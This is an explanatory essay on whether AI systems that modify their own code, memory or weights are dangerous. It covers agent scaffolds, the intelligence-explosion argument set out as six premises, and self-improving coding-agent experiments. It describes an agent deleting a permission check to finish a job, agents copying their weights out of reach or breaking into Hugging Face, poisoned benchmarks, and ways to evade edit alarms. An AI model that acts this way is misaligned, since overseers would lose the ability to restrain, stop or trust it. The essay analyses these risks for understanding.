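# Is an AI system dangerous if it can modify its own parameters or code?

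## What an AI system can change about itself

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own instructions, memory, program code or learned parameters. Programs that alter their own code have existed for a long time, and most are unremarkable. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer viruses do it to evade detection software, and some ordinary programs do it to make it harder to work out how they function. Neither kind of program becomes more capable this way. The worry about AI is that a system might improve itself, get better at improving itself, and eventually escape the control of the people who run it. But a system can change itself without its changes building on one another, and without anyone losing control of it.

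The idea of machines improving themselves is much older than any machine that could do so. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) considered the possibility of machines coming to dominate people. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing cited the book the one time he wrote about people losing control of machines. In 1950 Turing suggested building a simple program like a child's mind and educating it, which he thought would be easier than writing an adult mind directly. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Marvin Minsky, in remarks from 1966 that Yampolskiy collects, expected rapid evolution once a program could improve both itself and its model of itself. John von Neumann supposed that there was a critical size below which machines that build machines degenerate and above which each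 generation can outdo the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, supplied much of the present vocabulary. His "seed AI" is a system able to improve its own intelligence, including its architecture. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits his work of 2001 and 2007 with defining recursive self-improvement as growth in the capacity to improve, rather than better scores on a task.

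The term "seed AI" suggests a program that reads and rewrites its own source code. Language models don't fit that picture very well. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training rather than written by programmers. Giving these models tools revived the question. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers announced a plan to give language models access to millions of software interfaces. That August, Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, imagined a chatbot that is asked about an obscure point of Roman law, searches academic databases, and triggers its own training on what it finds before answering. They also imagined a chatbot writing code to incorporate into itself.

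### The loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. To do more than that, it needs a scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), an ordinary program that gives the model instructions, memory and tools and runs it in a loop. An agent is a model and scaffold acting together over many steps towards a goal. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

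*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold joins the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

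Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. After requesting the contents of two files, it requests an edit and another test run. All the tests pass, and the last message reports the fix. Reading and searching are the agent's sensors here, the channels through which it receives information. Editing is an effector, a channel through which it changes something. The command line is both, and Willison considers it the most powerful tool a coding agent has.

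The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Codex resends the full history every time, so the seemingly continuous agent is a fixed set of weights that the scaffold keeps calling with a growing text. The scaffold also carries out any action the model requests, which makes it the natural place for permission checks. A developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, and cap the number of turns or the money spent. In Anthropic's kit, both caps are off by default.

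### Where each part sits and who can write to it

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent system as

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

where $\Gamma$ is the architecture that routes control, $\psi_i$ are the underlying models, $C_i$ is the context (prompt and memory) and $W_i$ are the tools. Self-evolution is then a rule $f$ that takes the current system, a record $\tau$ of what it did and some feedback $r$, and returns a changed system: $f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$. Any of the four components may differ afterwards. An agent can also affect two things outside this list while leaving itself exactly as it was, namely the training of a later model and the number of copies running.

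| Part | Where it sits | Who normally has write access | Does a change outlast the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text files on the user's machine, plus text on the provider's server | Provider, employer and user; the agent too if it may edit the files | Yes in a file, no if someone only typed it into the chat |
| Stored memory | Files that the scaffold loads at the start of a session | The agent and the user | Yes, until one of them deletes it |
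| Scaffold code | A program on the user's machine or a company server | Its developers; an agent whose permissions reach those files | Yes |
| Weights | Very large files on the developer's servers, or on anyone's disk if the developer has published them | The developer's training systems, or whoever holds the published files | Yes, with experimental exceptions |
| Training of a successor | Code, data and scoring rules on the developer's computers | Research staff and, increasingly, their agents | Yes, in a different system |
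| Running copies | Processes on somebody's machines | Operators; agents that may start other agents | As long as the processes run |

A coding agent's instructions come in layers that different parties control. In Codex, the provider's server controls the highest-ranking message, while the program on the user's machine supplies the tool list and the base instructions, and the user can replace those instructions with their own file. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, separates the instruction files that people write from the notes that the model writes for itself. These notes are a modest form of self-modification that is already a routine product feature, on by default in local sessions. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation. The notes stay on disk as plain text that anyone using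 the machine can read or delete.

Anthropic also warns that the model treats both kinds of file as context and is not guaranteed to follow them. To block an action regardless of what the model produces, a developer has to use a permission setting or a hook, a small script that the scaffold runs at a fixed point. An agent that edits its instruction file changes the guidance it will get next time. If it could edit the settings or the scaffold, it could change the controls that block its actions.

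The weights are usually much harder for a system to reach. Codex connects to its model over the network, so an agent running on a laptop has no weights there to edit. Gao and colleagues call language models "fundamentally static" because they don't adapt their parameters while in use. Some research systems do update weights during a session, and a few experiments let a model direct changes to its own weights. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) order the kinds of change by how long they last. A revised answer lasts until the task ends, weight updates made during use last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

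AI systems' access to the training of their successors has widened the fastest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

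### Hard cases

When an agent saves a note for later, its weights and scaffold stay the same, but the next session's prompt will contain a line the agent wrote, which may change the output. Gao and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it has a "persistent, policy-changing effect." By that test, saving the note is a very mild form of self-modification, but changing plans halfway through a task doesn't count. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) likewise puts mid-task adaptation on a separate level, below any update to the model or the scaffold. An agent may also save a note because a person decided it should, as when a user asks Claude Code to remember a preference.

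An agent that rewrites its tools while its weights stay fixed is a more contentious case of self-modification. Anyone who identifies an AI with its weights could reply that the agent has changed only its equipment, as a carpenter does when regrinding a chisel. Chen and colleagues take the opposite view and call scaffold editing the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Their usage is better for a question about danger, because people have to control the running agent, and its behaviour depends on both its weights and its scaffold. The scaffold also holds the stopping rules, so a few edited lines there could matter more for control than a small shift in the weights.

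A model that trains a different model is building a successor, since the trainer itself doesn't change. This complicates the word "self". Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out that if each round replaces most of the code, it is unclear what has improved itself. He suggested reading "recursive self-improvement" as "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system builds a different system that is better at the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) goes further and includes a whole research arrangement of agents, people, automated tests and computers in the loop. On either reading, a line of models could improve recursively without any one model changing its own weights. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical and asks what the "self"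 is when something still has to generate the signal that one version is better than another.

A model that starts its own fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the weights of an already trained model) is a borderline case between self-modification and building a successor. Fine-tuning normally produces a new set of weights, and the running agent keeps using the old ones until a person or a program swaps them. Until the swap, this looks like building a successor. If the same deployment then runs on the new weights and keeps its memory and job, it is more natural to call the change self-modification. A person can also intervene at the swap, provided that the agent doesn't control it.

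Self-replication means making a working copy of oneself on another machine, and it involves no improvement. Coding agents routinely start subagents, and Claude Code can launch more sessions of itself from the command line, but these are extra calls to weights that stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can refuse them. The provider can't stop a copy this way if it takes the weights along, or runs on published weights on a machine that its operators don't control.

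None of these cases is yet recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at making the next one. The rule $f$ in the formula above can stay the same while the agent changes. *Vision in the Era of Agents* separates two levels of change. At the first, a fixed updater turns agent $\mathcal{A}_k$ into $\mathcal{A}_{k+1}$. At the next, experience also revises the updater, from $U_{k-1}$ to $U_k$, though the revised updater could be worse. In Yampolskiy's example, a system that buys more memory runs better but has not become better at improving itself. For that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

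Other definitions are based on autonomy. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses it in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 for AI research that needs no human intervention. Autonomy usually accompanies improvement that builds on itself, but either can occur without the other. A fully automated laboratory might produce successors that are no better at research than their makers, and human researchers might build tools that speed up each round of toolmaking. No one has yet met the autonomy standard. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "We are not there yet", and the AI Security Institute found that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

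### What "dangerous" means

The danger here is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires "no clear path to regaining control" and includes both cases where systems actively undermine their controls and cases where people passively hand control over. The first definition is more useful here because a shutdown command that works only most of the time is already a serious problem for anyone relying on it.

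Loss of control differs from ordinary malfunction, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* files it under malfunctions, next to reliability problems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists made-up information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as that report's examples of unreliability. Such failures can do great harm, and self-modification can cause them. For example, an agent might save a wrong note about how to run a test and then fail every morning for a week, until somebody deletes the line. That change would be harmful, but its operators would never have been at risk of losing control. A system could also escape control without changing any of its weights or files, by copying itself somewhere its operators can't follow. Scribner similarly says that recursive self-improvement is not dangerous by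 itself but becomes dangerous when human control is missing.

In misuse, unlike loss of control, a person directs the system. A criminal who uses an obedient agent to attack a bank still controls it, so the remedy is to stop the criminal. The distinction is less clear when a person deliberately releases a highly autonomous system, which the *Singapore Consensus* counts among the routes to loss of control. That person chose to release it, but if it then keeps running on machines that nobody can shut down, he has lost control of it too.

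## The argument from self-modification to loss of control

### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The argument starts with a paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

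Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He raises the possibility of danger only through the condition that the machine be docile, and the paragraph gives no reason to expect the machine to meet that condition or to fail it. Good (1962) had attached a similar condition three years earlier, writing that intelligent machines could make useful political suggestions if they were "properly 'motivated'". His ultraintelligent machine is a successor builder, because it designs other machines rather than editing itself. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* also quotes Good's forecast that such a machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that has little bearing on his reasoning.

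A machine smarter than its designers can presumably build something smarter than they could. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that this process can continue only if every gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. He finds it plausible, but also considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

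Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but "far more than necessary". Natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human brains through mutation, recombination and selection. A program less intelligent than a human programmer might therefore start the process if it searched for improvements more efficiently than evolution did and immediately used each one to find the next. Evolution didn't use its improvements this way, since it never used the brain of *Homo erectus* to plan later mutations.

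Yudkowsky also interpreted self-improvement broadly, to include editing code, writing a successor, building a better chip factory and earning money to rent more servers. Whether any of this leads to rapid growth in intelligence depends on how much additional thinking power a system gains from the thinking it puts in. He left open whether the result would be a "fizzle", an explosion or something in between. In his view, whether a fast takeoff would be good or bad depends on the system's goals.

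Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, a system's intelligence grows faster when more design effort goes into it and slower when it is harder to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, describes a "crossover" point at which much of the design effort comes from the system itself. After that, each smarter version contributes more effort than the last. Bostrom also mentions in his opening chapter that history seems to pass through ever faster modes of growth, but he adds that "we do not place much weight on this observation". He concludes that a fast or medium-speed takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* tries to restate the argument semi-formally and finds that it doesn't seem to hold.

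A fast takeoff alone does not imply a catastrophe. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which outlines the book as a set of separate theses, lists the other claims the argument needs. One is that the system would be able to bring the earth's resources, including people, under its control. Two more, from Bostrom (2012), are that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue similar intermediate goals.

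### Six premises

All these writers are arguing for parts of the same chain. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The system can change itself.
2. Some of the changes make it more capable.
3. The improvements compound, so that an improved system is better at making the next improvement.
4. The system, or someone directing it, has reason to keep going.
5. Its aims and safeguards do not reliably survive the changes.
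6. Outside limits do not stop it in time.

Good's paragraph is mostly about premises 2 (capability) and 3 (compounding). Yudkowsky set aside premises 4 (motive) and 6 (outside limits) and asked how fast a system could improve if it tried as hard as it could and met no new obstacles. He wanted to avoid a circular debate in which someone dismisses an intelligence explosion because monitoring would prevent it, then dismisses doubts about the monitoring because an explosion is impossible, so neither claim gets a full discussion.

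An AI with no drive to improve still satisfies premise 4 if people supply the motive, as when a company keeps ordering improvements. Companies already do this. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026), OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same article quotes Elon Musk as saying that people are "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improvements to his company's Grok models. OpenAI wrote, though, that whether to proceed must depend on the ability to preserve human control.

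Premise 5 holds if a system loses either its original aims or its safeguards, so it doesn't require the aims to drift. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI built to maximise the number of paperclips would not edit that goal, since a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Its aims were bad from the beginning and survive every change, but the safeguards can still fail, because a human reviewer who could restrain the first version may not be able to restrain the fifth.

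### Three versions

The explosive version of the argument depends on all six premises. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its software and buys or steals far more computing power. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to invent new physical technology and build itself faster processors.

In this argument, compounding makes the system powerful, and it also makes premise 6 easier to believe because people have so little time to react. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference that speed makes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The level rose that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had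 produced the same surplus on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Unlike a reactor, an AI might also work around whatever was holding it back.

The modest version drops premise 3. A few ordinary improvements could be enough if the system was already close to the point where people can't contain it. Chalmers describes a series with diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. That series levels off about 21% above its starting point, which is a fizzle by Yudkowsky's standards. But if the operators could contain the system only up to 15% above its starting point, the second round would take it past that limit. The modest version therefore depends on how close the system is to the limit of containment. Nobody knows that distance, and nobody has such a precise scale for measuring capability.

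Alan Turing held a similar view before Good. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing reached this conclusion by describing how machines might learn, without the loop of machines designing machines that was central to Good's argument.

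Giving up compounding has two drawbacks, however. First, defenders of the modest version can't use speed to explain why outside limits would fail. They have to show separately that people would miss the crucial round or couldn't undo it. Second, self-modification looks less special, because if two ordinary improvements are enough, two improvements by the developer's own engineers would be enough as well. Self-modification adds the possibility that the system takes the step between two inspections, without anyone having decided that it should.

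The safety-loss version of the argument needs only premises 1 and 5. For example, a coding agent that keeps running into a permission check might delete the check from its settings to finish a job. It would then operate without that check, even though it is no better at coding and may never edit its settings again.

Whether this counts as loss of control depends on what the agent deleted. If it deleted a rule against touching the customer database, it is now unsafe, but its operators can still switch it off and restore the file. If it deleted the code that carries out their stop command, they have lost control only if they have no other way to stop it. So premises 1 and 5 are enough to conclude that a system is unsafe, but concluding that its operators have lost control usually requires premise 6 as well.

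### Where the argument can break

A sceptic can work through the same six premises. Breaking one of them defeats every version that needs it and leaves the others standing.

| Premise | What would break it | Versions defeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It can change itself | The system has no write access to any part of itself and can't get any | All three |
| 2. Some changes make it more capable | Its edits don't help, or help only with skills that have no bearing on control | Explosive, modest |
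| 3. Improvements compound | Each round brings less than the one before, or hits a bottleneck | Explosive |
| 4. Something keeps it going | Neither the system nor its operators have reason to continue | Explosive, modest |
| 5. Aims and safeguards don't reliably survive | Both carry over intact through every change | All three |
| 6. Outside limits fail | People notice and step in early enough, or the system runs out of chips, money or power | Explosive, modest |

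The explosive version is the most likely to fail because it depends on the most premises. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 26% for the explosive version's six premises, 33% for the modest version's five, and 64% for the safety-loss version's two. These numbers are only an illustration. The premises are not independent, since a system that improves quickly is also harder to stop.

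A common objection to premise 2 is that having access to parameters or code doesn't mean being able to improve them. A person with a complete list of a language model's weights would see billions of numbers and have no idea which ones to change. The model would be in much the same position, but it may not need to know. Training programs adjust weights without anybody understanding them one by one, so a system that can start a training run has to choose the data and a way of scoring the results, which is closer to ordinary programming. Blind trial and error can also substitute for understanding, though it can take a huge number of attempts. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that natural selection went through $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ organisms before it reached humans. The objection is right that access alone doesn't bring improvement, but it has less force against a system that can already program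 well.

Chalmers raises another doubt about the same premise. A system might become steadily better at programming without getting better at solving social problems or waging war. He suspects that enough abilities improve together for an intelligence explosion to matter, but treats this as an open question. The abilities relevant to loss of control include getting past security software, which is largely a programming skill, and avoiding detection.

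The most serious objection to the explosive version concerns premise 3. Good writes "unquestionably" without considering that improvements may get harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Better researchers don't replenish the supply of easy discoveries, so Thorstad expects artificial researchers to meet the same problem. He adds that a claim as extraordinary as sustained, accelerating growth needs extraordinary evidence.

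Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that a fairly small difference in design ability, between Turing and an average person, led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easiest discoveries. He doesn't deny that progress can speed up for a while, but he argues that one early example doesn't show it will keep speeding up through many rounds of improvement, and he seems right about that.

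Recent experience is inconclusive. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models train new systems have so far brought minor improvements. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks companies are now much closer to bigger advances. He expects the work to speed up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

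Thorstad's objection applies to growth by many orders of magnitude, and he concedes that diminishing returns may not do much to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The modest version of the argument requires only a small advance, so someone could accept everything Thorstad says about diminishing returns and still worry about a system that is two improvements away from escaping its operators.

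### Whether granting access makes a difference

The premises don't settle whether it matters that a developer grants a system access to its own parameters or code. The permission would seem to change nothing, because a capable enough system could perhaps get that access anyway, and a less capable one couldn't do anything useful with it.

*We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, a forum discussion, supports the first half of this dilemma. One commenter describes self-modification as "just running a program that looks like yourself, with some changes." A system could run the altered program on a rented cloud server, or it could exploit a security flaw. Security engineers have studied for decades how to stop unauthorised code from running, and they still find new flaws every year. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used flaws of this kind to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing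 AI models. Scribner discusses the incident in connection with self-improving AI, although the agents gained unauthorised access rather than modifying themselves.

The dilemma fails if systems can make use of access to their own code or weights before they can take that access without permission, and there is good reason to expect that order. Rewriting a scaffold takes ordinary programming skill. To change a closed model's weights without permission, a system would first have to get them out of a company that is trying to protect them. Renting a server doesn't help if the system can't copy its weights there. If the weights are published, the system doesn't need to steal them, so withholding permission achieves much less.

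The second half of the dilemma is wrong for the safety-loss version of the argument. A system too clumsy to improve itself may still be able to delete the line of code that restrains it, and its clumsiness makes such an accident more likely.

Forbidding an AI system to modify itself can help even if the system is able to break in and do so anyway. If an agent is not allowed to edit its own scaffold, any edit it makes there is a warning sign, and its operators can set an alarm for it. Once they allow such edits, a dangerous one looks like all the others. An agent could still evade the alarm by breaking in without leaving a trace, but that is harder than just breaking in.

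One participant in the forum discussion replied that learning also changes an agent, and that developers can hardly do without learning. They could probably switch off deeper kinds of self-modification, at least until a system became advanced enough to handle the problem itself. How much this would help depends on which part of the system would be modified. If the weights are on a guarded server, there may be a long period in which the system could modify them if given access but could not get access on its own. There may be almost no such period for notes and scaffold files on a user's laptop, because a coding agent that can run commands there can often edit them already.

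## Agents that rewrite their own code

The first two premises, that a system can change itself and that some of the changes make it more capable, are easiest to test on an agent whose weights stay fixed while its scaffold changes. Coding agents can already edit code, and a benchmark can score each new version. Several research groups have built such agents since 2024.

### From proof to testing

The best-known design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It borrows the logician Kurt Gödel's method of making formal statements refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's essay *2006* (2007) describes a machine that starts with axioms about its own hardware and software, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that the user chooses. A proof searcher then checks pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a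 candidate proof that running the program would increase utility. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds a valid proof. Because the proof searcher is part of the software, a rewrite may delete it.

If the axioms were right, such a machine would never make a change that lowered its expected utility, but the proofs it needs are hard to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system help. In their example, an extra tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task. A proof would require a theory of how billions of weights respond to new text, and nobody has such a theory.

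Later designs kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an early version, a program that inspects and changes its own code in memory while running, then evaluates whether its logic has improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores every new version on a coding benchmark. A test gives a far weaker guarantee than a proof, since a score on sixty tasks is noisy and reflects only what those tasks measure. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) used poisoned benchmarks to steer such agents into writing insecure code.

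### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run begins with a single, deliberately simple agent. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, and has two tools: a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. People have checked that the problems can be solved.

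1. The agent attempts benchmark tasks in stages. Ten tasks show whether it can edit code at all, and fifty more give a rough score. The strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the agent failed, together with the agent's code and the hidden tests. A fixed prompt asks it for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, and tells it to avoid fixes that suit only one project.
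3. The o1 model writes its proposal up as a problem report, like the ones in the benchmark.
4. The agent works on that report as it would on any other, except that the code it edits is its own. The result is a new agent.
5. The new agent takes the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it goes into an archive with all its predecessors. Otherwise the program discards it. On SWE-bench, about half of the new agents passed this check.
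6. The program draws the next parents from the archive at random, with weights that depend on score and number of offspring.

The chance $p_i$ of choosing agent $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and already has ten such children is about as likely to be chosen as a childless agent that solves only a fifth. This looks wasteful, but a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two, at rounds 4 and 56, that did worse than their own parents.

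After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The changes were sensible and conventional. The agent got an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single string, and it began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. One edit made it retry whenever its patch was empty or changed only the test files.

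On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, o3-mini (a small OpenAI model) solved the tasks while Claude wrote the modifications. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is more reliable, because choosing the best agent by its score on a small sample inflates that score. The gains carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points.

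Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. Its SWE-bench score reached only 23.0% without the archive, when each agent had to build on the latest working version. It reached 39.0% with the archive but with the original agent making every modification. So 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain came without improving the agent that makes the modifications. The other 11 points are the evidence that a better coding agent is also better at modifying coding agents, but they would be more convincing with repeated runs on SWE-bench. Three runs on Polyglot, a much cheaper benchmark, gave fairly consistent scores, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

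### Can the improver itself be rewritten?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent changes its own code, but a fixed prompt to o1 strongly influences which changes it makes. The agent can't edit that prompt, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system in which the best agent so far reads through the archive of earlier agents, picks an improvement and makes it. The agent's prompts, tools and helper agents are all in the code it can edit, so it can also change how it improves itself. Agents are ranked by a fixed formula that gives half the weight to benchmark scores and a quarter each to low cost and speed, and only the top-ranked agent can produce the next version.

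This agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for a helper that handles hard reasoning. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, and was 51% in the final round. The score had reached 47% by round 9 but fell to 27% at round 13, one round before the peak. The standard error on 50 tasks is about seven points, and the same tasks helped to select the agents, so 53% is probably a little too high.

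Robeyns and colleagues stopped each attempt after five minutes, which they say probably lowered the 17% starting score, and much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, the agent's score rose only from 65% to 71%.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in letting an agent change how it improves itself. It puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes modifications into one program, and lets the agent edit all of it. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents. The agent could not change the evaluation or, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen.

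For coding, this freedom made little difference. With the same model settings and 80 rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagent went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark (median of five runs). It started lower than the Darwin Gödel Machine and ended slightly lower. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt, written by people who understood coding agents, was apparently good enough.

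Outside coding, the editable improver did much better than the fixed prompt, which was close to useless. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 rounds that also covered a robotics task, hyperagents scored 0.71 and the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, which was not significantly different statistically from the hyperagents' score. All of them started at zero because the first agent didn't produce answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

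Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements carried over to a new task. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build agents to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the transferred improvers produced graders with 0.63 accuracy, compared with 0.0 for the original improver. Transferring only the improving part gave almost the full benefit. That part had gained a score tracker and a memory for its own conclusions, including a note that one earlier version was accurate but too harsh and that a later one was better balanced. So the modifications did improve the ability to make modifications, from a very low starting point. The head start mattered less in longer runs. After 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents scored 0.64 and fresh ones 0.61, a difference that could be chance.

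All of this satisfies the first premise only because people gave the agents write access and built the testing machinery around them.

### Newer systems

Most successors have tried to make better use of the testing budget. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the Huxley-Gödel Machine next in the line. That system selects a parent agent by how well all its descendants perform, so an agent with an ordinary score can be selected if its descendants do well.

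*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes what an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. This system sometimes shows the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from bad luck. At other times it shows the agent how one from another branch handled the same task. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, above GPT-5's leaderboard score. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

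*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that applies the method to agents that do AI research. It started from a simple agent that revises code to improve a numerical score, such as the accuracy of a model the code trains. Each version of the agent got the same budget and was graded on data it never saw. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four benchmarks not used to select rewrites, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent.

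The title slightly overstates what happened, however. Each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next round, but the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the editing in the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues gave the editing to one of the evolved agents, it kept finding improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was any better at finding them.

### Does a fixed model set a ceiling?

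One objection is that rewriting the scaffold leaves the model unchanged. A better scaffold can help the model use the abilities it has, but the gains will eventually run out. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, state the objection formally. Let quality run from 0 to 1, let $V_0$ be the agent's starting quality, and let $V^*(W)$ be the best that weights $W$ can achieve with any scaffold the model is able to build. If round $t$ adds a gain of $\eta_t$, then

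$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le V^*(W)-V_0$$

If total improvement has a finite limit, an endless series of gains must shrink towards zero. In one comparison, the model is a craftsman's hands and the scaffold is the workshop. Sharper tools let the same hands do more, but rearranging the workshop doesn't make them more dexterous.

If one accepts that the limit exists, the mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how high the limit is or that progress toward it will be smooth. An agent might write a tool that isolates failing tests and suddenly be able to check a whole class of repairs that it previously had to guess at. Its progress could be flat for a while and then jump, even though its weights stay the same.

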